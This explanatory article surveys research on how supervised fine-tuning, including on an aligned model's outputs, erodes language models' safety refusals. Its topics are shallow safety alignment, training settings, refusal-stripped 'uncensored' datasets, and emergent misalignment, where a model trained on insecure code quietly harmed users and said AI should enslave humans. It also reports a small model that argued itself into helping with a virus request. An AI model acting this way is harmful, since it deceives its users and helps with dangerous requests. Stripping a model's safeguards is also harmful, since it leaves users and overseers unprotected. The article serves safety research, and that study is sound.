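# Fine-tuning on aligned models' outputs or on a model's own: what alignment survives

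## Training responses, the model being trained, and two meanings of alignment

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, pair each one with a written response, and train a language model to make it more likely to produce responses like those. They use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and often use it again later to teach a finished assistant a speciality such as mathematics or a company's house style. The responses can come from people, from another model, or from the model being trained. Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and how much of its earlier good behaviour survives depends partly on where the responses came from.

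### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model answers that the capital is Paris.

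SFT uses the same prediction task as pretraining but on different text. The model now predicts the response in each prompt-response pair, and developers usually mask the prompt so that the model doesn't also learn to imitate users. Preference training typically follows, and it also gives the model examples to avoid, whereas SFT only gives it text to imitate. People or other models judge which of two responses is better, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate reward model to score what the model writes during training, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the judged pairs.

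People wrote most of the early SFT responses. According to Lambert, stronger models now write most SFT responses, because they write better answers at scale than most people can.

### The loss, and a score for how familiar a text is

Call the model in training the target model, with parameters $\theta$, and the text that SFT makes more likely the training response. For a prompt $x$ and a training response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the target model's log-probability for the whole response is a sum over tokens:

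$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by the length gives the mean log-likelihood,

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

and the cross-entropy loss that SFT minimises is the same number with its sign flipped, $L_{\text{CE}}=-r_\theta(x,y)$. This is the form that Fan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use. The division matters when comparing responses. A 40-token answer at −2.1 per token totals −84, and a 200-token answer at −0.9 per token totals −180, so the raw totals would rank the more predictable text as the less likely one. It also makes scores from two models roughly comparable when they cut the same text into different numbers of tokens.

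Raising $e$ to the mean log-likelihood gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is one divided by that number. Low perplexity, like high mean log-likelihood, means that the model assigns high probability to the text's tokens on average.

At each position, the model assigns a raw score to every token in its vocabulary. In SFT, the gradient of the loss at that position raises the training token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The score therefore hardly changes if the token's probability is 0.99, but gets nearly the largest possible increase if it is 0.05. The probability the training token gains is taken from the tokens the model would otherwise have written there.

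### Three choices that papers run together

Fine-tuning involves three separate choices, which are who or what writes the training responses, which loss to use, and which model to start from. Experiments often change two of these at once and attribute the result to only one.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, kept the questions and the SFT loss but replaced human-written solutions with ones by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. Fan and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, PoFT, rewards the target model for giving the data a higher mean log-likelihood than aligned models give it. The training responses come from fixed datasets, and the aligned models only score them. The paper's subtitle speaks of "favoring" the target model, which is easy to misread as training on that model's own writing.

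In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT on answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, SFT on correct answers that the target model wrote before training, and reinforcement learning. The two SFT runs share a loss and a starting model, so a difference in their results points to which model wrote the answers, or to which prompts survived the filter for correct answers. Reinforcement learning differs from both SFT runs in its loss and in sampling new responses throughout training, so a plain comparison with SFT can't show which of these caused a difference in results.

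The starting model gets the least attention. Fan and colleagues started from base models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-3-8B, while Ren and colleagues and Chen and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions. A base model has no safety training to lose, so an experiment that starts with one can show how well a method builds an assistant, but not whether the method preserves an assistant's refusals.

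A model can show some safe behaviour without any safety training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) treats base models as not refusing by default, but finds that they already contain the internal signal that chat models use for refusal. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three newer base models on 200 plainly harmful requests and recorded refusal rates of 97.5% for a Qwen model, 47.5% for a LLaMA model and 29.5% for a Ministral model. The likely cause is filtered data or safety examples mixed into pretraining. Developers can also build safety into pretraining deliberately, which in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) cut the share of unsafe prompts that a base model went along with from 44% to 11%. It is therefore more sensible to measure the particular starting model's baseline than to assume it is zero.

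### Following instructions, and refusing harm while staying helpful

Fan and colleagues define alignment as giving a pretrained model the ability to follow instructions. In safety research, the word usually means that a model declines to help with harm and still helps with everything else. A model can have one without the other. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an instruction-following model, complied with about 70% of a benchmark of harmful requests. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found eight models that fulfilled more than half of its unsafe instructions. Papers on fine-tuning tend to use "aligned model" for a model already trained to follow instructions. Such a model may or may not have had safety training too, so it is worth checking each time.

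Researchers test the two properties separately. For instruction following, they mostly use chat benchmarks with a strong model as the judge. In MT-Bench, the judge grades answers to two-turn questions, and in AlpacaEval 2.0 it chooses between the model's answer and a reference answer. The PoFT experiments used GPT-4 as the judge for both. The prompts in these benchmarks are ordinary requests, so a model could stop refusing harmful requests entirely and keep its score.

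To measure safety, researchers send a model harmful requests and record the refusal rate, which is the share it declines, or the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share it complies with. A lower ASR is safer. The term comes from work on jailbreaks, but it also covers harmful requests that don't use one. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both measures, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Lambert reproduces a well-known example in which an early chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process, objected to harming "any other living being".

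*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032). In *SSP-Bench* (2026), however, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the two studies used different models and prompts, and several models in the Al Hasan and Biswas audit complied with so few harmful prompts that a few outliers could dominate the correlation.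 In either case, a claim that fine-tuning "preserved safety" needs both rates, measured before and after fine-tuning.

### What keyword matching misses

The cheapest way to count refusals is to search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". No phrase, no refusal. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found the technique in 14 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, and then tested it. They applied eight evaluators to the same outputs, including 1,040 responses that one of the authors had labelled by hand. The annotator found 48 harmful responses. Keyword matching missed 7 of them and added 27 that the annotator had judged harmless, so it reported 68 successes in place of 48. One kind of false alarm is easy to picture: a model asked for fake news produces an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, notes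 that it is false, and counts as a successful attack because it never apologised. (One person's labels are a reference point, not the truth, as the paper grants.)

Partial refusals are even harder to classify with a phrase list, which can only label a response as a refusal or not. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses a judge model to grade how far a response refuses on five levels, ranging from a direct answer, through hedged help that omits key details, to a complete refusal that also rejects safe, related requests.

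Fine-tuning makes this worse because it changes how a model words its responses. A model trained on terse answers may start refusing with a bare "No", and a badly trained one may produce nonsense. Most phrase lists would record both as compliance. Lists of harmful words can also misjudge responses. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) shows a polite refusal scoring 30 for harm because it contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address", while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores 0.

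Keyword counts have some value, but they deserve more trust as a measure of over-refusal than of ASR. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) checked them by hand and found that they caught most refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, with a minor gap from human labels on harmful prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise found that two judge models agreed closely about over-refusal and much less about harm. When a judge model replaces keywords, the ASR still depends on the chosen cutoff. On identical 1-to-5 harm scores, Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% when a 3 counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

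### On-policy data and the two directions of KL divergence

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current target model. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a textbook, GPT-4, or an earlier version of the target model. Responses that the target model generated before training are therefore on-policy for the first update but become off-policy as its parameters change. Chen and colleagues call data "approximately on-policy" when the target model generates a new batch at the start of each pass through the prompts.

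To say how far training has moved a model, or how far a model is from its data, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{z}P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order because it averages over outcomes weighted by $P$, the first distribution. Suppose the data contain two wordings of an answer equally often, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. With the data first (forward KL), the divergence is about 1.27, mostly because the model gives so little probability to a wording that makes up half the data. With the model first (reverse KL), it is about 0.60, because the model rarely produces that wording and so it contributes little to the average. Forward KL therefore penalizes a model for leaving things out, while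 reverse KL penalizes it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the other distribution.

Cross-entropy equals the forward KL from the data to the model plus a term that depends only on the data, so SFT on a fixed dataset minimises forward KL. Estimating forward KL requires text from the data, while estimating reverse KL requires samples from the target model, so on-policy data and reverse KL often appear together. They are still separate choices, since a developer can run ordinary SFT on responses the target model has just written.

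### One problem, three training responses

Ren and colleagues print a problem from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, that asks for the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The dataset's solution is little more than one line, the square root of 64 + 225, which is 17. GPT-4's solution states the distance formula, substitutes the coordinates and works down to 17. This example assumes that the target model, on its own, also reaches 17 but phrases its solution differently. The scores below are illustrative values for the target model's mean log-likelihoods before any training.

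| Training response | Mean log-likelihood | Typical probability per token | Push on a typical token ($1-p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse dataset answer | −2.1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Stronger model's answer | −0.9 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Target model's own wording | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

All three responses are correct, and the target model could already solve the problem. Yet SFT on the dataset answer sharply raises the probability of many tokens, mostly teaching the model to write just the formula, without an introduction or explanation. This makes the model's earlier, fuller style less likely. Training on GPT-4's answer has a weaker effect because much of the phrasing is already close to what the target model would say. Training on a response in the target model's own wording changes little.

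Averages hide some of this. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) plots the perplexity of one MATH solution token by token. The dataset's version often spikes to 6 to 8 (a probability of roughly 0.12 to 0.17), while the model's own version rarely rises above 2. Over the whole MATH training set, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average perplexity of 2.45 on the dataset's answers, 2.11 on answers it had rephrased and 1.34 on answers it had written itself. For MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the figures were 4.83, 1.69 and 1.16. Converted to log-probabilities, the dataset answers average about −0.9 for MATH and −1.6 for MBPP, so the −2.1 in the table is lower than the average in either set, though the table's order is right. Ren and colleagues also found human-written answers less predictable to the target model than answers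 by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 or the target model itself. Their Mistral-7B-Instruct model scored 20.6% on algebra after training on the dataset's solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's.

None of these scores measures whether an answer is right. If the target model had written the wrong answer, 16, in its usual phrasing, the mean log-likelihood might still have been near −0.3, and SFT would have reinforced the mistake with equally small changes to the model. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) shows that poor answers can score well. Answers requested to be as repetitive and padded as possible had lower perplexity than GPT-4's.

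## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on correct, useful and harmless responses can still make it more likely to help with something dangerous. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the safety-trained chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on public datasets not designed to cause harm. Alpaca has about 50,000 everyday instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000 prompt-response pairs written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only with Llama-2, has questions and answers about images.

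They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of misuse that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. Later studies reuse these prompts under the name HEx-PHI.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
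| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama-2 runs used the settings in the official fine-tuning guide, so careless training can't explain the rise. The system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) can't explain it either, because although it varied between datasets, it stayed the same before and after training. Both models' safety weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other kinds of misuse, perhaps because their safety training had covered those areas less well. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate came down to 21.8% with 250 refusals and was 22.1% with 1,000. Deliberate training on harmful examples can remove far more of a model's safeguards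 than this ordinary fine-tuning did.

How much safety a model loses varies widely with the model and the task. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on three tasks. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 23.4% with dialogue summaries, to 15.4% with database queries, and to only 3.3% with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% on the same tasks.

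Newer models have the same weakness. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on GSM8K and on SQL database queries, and measured how the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI changed as the number of passes through the data (epochs) grew.

| Model | Before | Maths, 5 epochs | Maths, 20 epochs | SQL, 5 epochs | SQL, 20 epochs |
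|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

The attack success rate rose with every extra round of training. In the 2023 experiments, more epochs did not reliably make models more harmful, possibly because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

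### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples. Before fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate (ASR) on 520 harmful instructions was 0%, as judged by GPT-3.5. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the ASR averaged 13.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so it mattered which examples were drawn.

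To find out which examples were responsible, the researchers estimated what one training step on a harmless example $z$ does to the loss on a harmful answer $z'$. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the step takes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z';\theta)\rangle.$$

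A positive product means that learning the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. The researchers scored each Alpaca example this way against a few known harmful answers, then subtracted its score against refusals of the same requests. Training on the 100 highest-scoring examples gave an ASR of 66.5%, and training on the 100 lowest gave 3.8%. Without the subtraction, the lowest-scoring examples gave a slightly higher ASR than the highest-scoring ones (53.1% against 46.6%).

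Many of the examples that weakened safety most were lists and maths questions. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen list questions produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.4%, and 100 randomly chosen maths questions produced 56.3%. He et al. also reformatted the responses in their random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the front, which raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the most informative result in the paper, because the questions and training settings stayed the same and the content of the answers hardly changed. A filter that looks for dangerous subject matter would have accepted both versions.

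They also tried to keep the benefit of maths training without the damage to safety. A hundred random GSM8K examples raised the model's maths accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0% and its ASR to 41.0%. The hundred lowest-scoring examples gave an accuracy of 19.2% and an ASR of 19.4%. They treat the two accuracies as similar, which is consistent with the spread between runs, but the gains are too small to show much about whether safer data teach the task equally well.

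### Why the first few tokens matter

To score their examples, He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens of each response, which proved more informative than the whole response. That fits a 2024 explanation by Qi and colleagues, called shallow safety alignment, which holds that safety training mostly changes how a response begins.

The explanation starts with how formulaic refusals are. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI prompts. Such an opening is enough to prevent most harmful responses, even in the base version of Llama-2. The base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of the prompts, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because pretraining had already taught it how such sentences normally continue.

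This gives safety training a shortcut. The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Training can push the whole product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. To see whether this had happened in real models, the researchers compared chat models with their base versions at each token position in a set of harmful answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence between the two versions was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

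The usual training methods do little to change the later tokens of a model's responses. People who write SFT examples don't write responses that start to explain a crime and then refuse. In RLHF the model learns from its own samples, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuation that the reward model would penalise.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes this model on ordinary tasks, where the training responses start answering immediately with "1.", "Here is" or the first line of a calculation. SFT makes such openings more likely, and because the same parameters produce the openings for every prompt, some of the change carries over to harmful prompts. As a hypothetical example, say the model gives harmful requests a compliant opening 1% of the time, and 80% of responses with that opening turn out harmful, so the ASR is 0.8%. If fine-tuning raises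 the chance of a compliant opening to 25% and changes nothing else, the ASR rises to 20%.

The evidence for this last step is less direct than for the earlier ones. The paper's main token-by-token measurements of fine-tuning come from harmful training data, and for harmless data it says only that early tokens "may also play an important role". But two of its interventions support the idea. A loss that mainly restrains changes to the first five tokens prevents most of the damage from harmless data. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Afterwards the model differed from its base version much further into harmful answers, and it lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless tasks.

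Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use the same idea to filter training data. They take the model's raw score for "I" as the first token of its response to a harmful prompt, subtract the score for "Sure", and estimate how much each training example would lower the difference. In one check, they trained on harmful responses that began with "I can help", and the score for "Sure" still rose considerably, so the model had learned more than the particular words in the data. The filter kept the ASR below 6% in their tests, but many of those datasets also contained openly harmful examples, which are presumably easier to catch than a harmless list.

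Safety training can be shallow in its effect on what a model writes, but the model's internal state may contain more information about harm than its output shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the model's internal state there. The further a harmful response had got, the more clearly the state distinguished it from a harmless one. Safety training can also be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

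### Learning rate, batch size and the distance a model moves

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that poor training settings, more than any inherent conflict between usefulness and safety, often cause the loss of safety. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the batch size sets how many examples the update averages over, so a high rate with small batches produces large, erratic updates. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that Llama-2 lost more of its safety under such settings.

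Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.96%, measured by keyword matching. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and the number of batches combined before each update, with more epochs where learning was slow, found a combination that lowered the ASR to 4.62%. The model's MT-Bench score for instruction following rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67.

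Their explanation is that safe behaviour occupies a small region around the original weights, which an earlier paper called a safety basin, whereas general ability survives over a wider one. To support this, they added random noise to Llama-2's weights, without using any training data, and found a noise level at which its safety had disappeared but its MT-Bench score had dropped only gradually. The model had no compliant openings to learn from, so the shallow-safety account can't fully explain the loss of safety, though a refusal that depends on a few tokens might well be the first thing that noise destroys. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved further tended to have a higher ASR.

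How far the weights move doesn't fully explain the loss of safety either. When Kim and colleagues added a simple penalty for moving away from the original weights, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 14.42% on Dolly and did not change on Alpaca. The direction of the movement also seems to matter. *AsFT* reports that a model stays safe when its weights move along the line connecting its unaligned and aligned versions, but quickly becomes unsafe when they move at right angles to it.

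The improvement from better settings also has limits. Two smaller models still had fairly high ASRs, 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.27% for Phi-3, down from 63.46% and 49.04% with ordinary fine-tuning. On WildJailbreak, a harder set of disguised harmful requests, better settings lowered Llama-2's ASR only from 57.50% to 48.85%. All three models also did 5 to 9 points worse on the benchmark's harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from extra caution. Averaging the weights across training worked better for Llama-2, with an ASR of 2.50% and almost no loss on the harmless prompts.

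In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well two kinds of safety-conscious fine-tuning can achieve both safety and capability. They also analyse how those limits depend on data similarity, context overlap and the shape of the safety loss. If these limits constrain fine-tuning in practice, better settings can find a good compromise between safety and capability but can't eliminate the trade-off.

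The two explanations make different predictions. If openings matter, changing how the responses begin should change the ASR even with identical settings, as it did in the list experiment. If step size matters, identical data should do less harm under gentler training, as it did in the search over settings. Both predictions hold, so most likely the data largely determine the direction in which a model changes, and the settings determine how far. Rewriting the training responses in the model's own words also reduces the loss of safety. Either explanation could account for this, since familiar text both keeps the model's usual openings and requires smaller updates.

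One result from Kim and colleagues is hard to explain by training settings. They also trained Llama-2 on Orca, whose responses are detailed explanations by GPT-4. The ASR was 0.0% with 15,000 Orca examples and 0.19% with 50,000, and both models had better MT-Bench scores than the one trained on Dolly. These results don't establish that responses from an aligned model are safe to train on. Alpaca's responses also came from a model that could follow instructions, and Orca differs from Alpaca in prompts, style and answer length, which the experiment doesn't separate.

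Comparisons between papers also need care. After training on GSM8K, the same Llama-2 chat model had an attack success rate of 41.0% in one study and 3.3% in another. The first study trained on 100 examples for five epochs, with a learning rate that the 2023 paper describes as aggressive. The two studies also used different test prompts and judges.

### What changes inside the model

Two studies from 2026 look for the cause in the model's gradients and internal states, and reach different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between objectives. They computed the gradients that would preserve refusals and those that would improve maths or coding, and found that the safety gradients lay within a small set of directions, while the task gradients spread over many more. The two often pointed in partly opposite directions, so that a step towards better maths also undid a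 little safety. This would explain why the attack success rate in their experiments rose with every additional epoch. They report that removing the conflicting part of each update recovers nearly all of the original safety without hurting task performance.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that such a conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, its ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. After Llama-3.1 was trained on 10,000 additional refusal examples, its ASR still rose from 0% to 59.6%.

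In their view, the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal, a step they call routing. To test this, they decoded the model's intermediate states into tokens, layer by layer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. Making the damaged model start with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also cut its ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no retraining. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning displaces safe behaviour without erasing it. Quick recovery is useful to developers, but Guo and colleagues tracked side effects with knowledge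 tests, and those scores would hardly change if the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

Some of the more technical evidence for routing is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. In part of the final layer, this sensitivity grew 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. But their measure squares the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which grows whenever the refusal becomes less likely, so some of the increase is probably an effect of lost safety. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That state almost directly determines the next token, so copying it would remove nearly any difference between two models. Copying earlier layers had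 less effect, which is better evidence of where the change happens.

Their test of the conflict explanation also has a gap, because their ranking of examples, as they describe it, leaves out the comparison with refusals. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful answers, and training on these still gave an ASR of 52.7%, against 76.2% for random examples. He and colleagues had already found that, without the comparison with refusals, the supposedly safest examples gave an ASR of 53.1%. Adding it reduced the ASR to 3.8%, though on an older model. Under a second ranking method, low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in two of the three versions of Llama-3.1 and more in the third. So low-conflict data can certainly do harm, but how far a good ranking could reduce that harm on current models remains unsettled.

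The training in these experiments was also harsh. It changed all the weights, at the same high learning rate that He and colleagues had used. Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than guessing among four options. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the ASR after 100 examples was only 2.4% and the MMLU score hardly moved. That supports the case for gentler training, but after 5,000 examples the LoRA model's ASR was 44.8%, even though its MMLU score was still 65.3%. Guo and colleagues caution that they tested only mid-sized open models and that much larger ones may behave differently.

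### When the damage goes beyond refusals

Narrow training can change more than refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose responses contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those eight questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was much lower on a wider set of questions.

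In the controls, training on secure code had no such effect, so coding data alone did not cause it. Insecure code alone was not enough either, because the effect disappeared when the prompts asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The effect seems to depend on what the responses imply about the assistant that writes them, in this case that it quietly harms its users. Unlike recipes or sums, these data are therefore not harmless, even though the developer might not know that the code was flawed. The later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

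Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests and accepted far fewer than the compliant model, but it gave more misaligned answers to the open questions. Measuring only the attack success rate after fine-tuning would have missed almost all of the change in the insecure-code model.

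## What a model learns from an aligned model's outputs

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 both complied with more harmful requests after training on Alpaca, whose responses came from a model that could already follow instructions. So training on a well-behaved model's responses is not enough to preserve safety. Researchers call training on another model's responses imitation, or distillation. The model that writes the responses is the teacher, and many papers call the model trained on them the student.

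The effect on safety depends first on whether the target model already has safety training. A base model has little alignment to lose and can gain a lot. A safety-trained model already refuses most harmful requests, so imitating the teacher may weaken those refusals, and the model learns only what the teacher's text contains.

### Where safety drops out of the procedure

A developer chooses prompts, samples a response to each from the teacher, discards responses that fail some check, and runs SFT on the rest. Because SFT minimises forward KL, this pulls the target model towards the teacher, but only on the chosen prompts. If those prompts only ask about recipes and Python, the training data will contain no examples of the teacher refusing. The target model's response to a question about explosives then depends on how this training generalises, and it often generalises badly.

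Filtering a teacher's outputs changes what the target model learns from them. Suppose the teacher refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the developer drops every response containing "I'm sorry" because it looks unhelpful. The 50 responses left all comply, as if the teacher never refused. In 2023 the developer Eric Hartford deliberately removed refusals and moralising from WizardLM, an imitation dataset, trained Meta's LLaMA on the rest, and released the result as an "uncensored" model. Someone who filters for length or helpfulness could remove refusals by accident.

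Sampling can also lose information. The teacher may have had safety rules in its system prompt, or reasoned privately before answering, but the training response usually contains only the final text. Including the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the target model will reason well. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a larger model's written reasoning about safety policies, then asked it how a mad scientist in a novel might make a virus deadlier. One sampled response declined. In another, the model imitated the teacher's careful reasoning but checked the request against the wrong policy, the one on harassment and hate, found nothing hateful, and concluded that it could comply.

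### What a base model can gain

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released *Alpaca*, a version of the base model LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, whose responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating the data cost less than $500. In a small blind comparison that the team itself judged, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Several similar models followed within weeks, and it began to look as if anyone could copy a commercial assistant cheaply.

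For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered closely. Using a larger base model improved performance, but adding more imitation data hardly did. The models had learned to sound fluent and confident whether or not they were right, and the crowd workers had mostly rated them on that style.

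Copying an aligned model's style has some value for safety. The imitation models produced less toxic text than the base models they started from. But the toxicity test measures how a model continues a passage, and a model can politely explain how to do something dangerous.

Later work suggests that the pessimism about capability was too broad. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 responses, most of them with long worked reasoning. Its distilled 7B model solved 55.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A distilled 32B model solved 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. These results can be reconciled with the 2023 paper. The base models were much stronger, and the data concentrated on the kind of problem in the test, a condition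 under which Gudibande and colleagues had also found that imitation worked.

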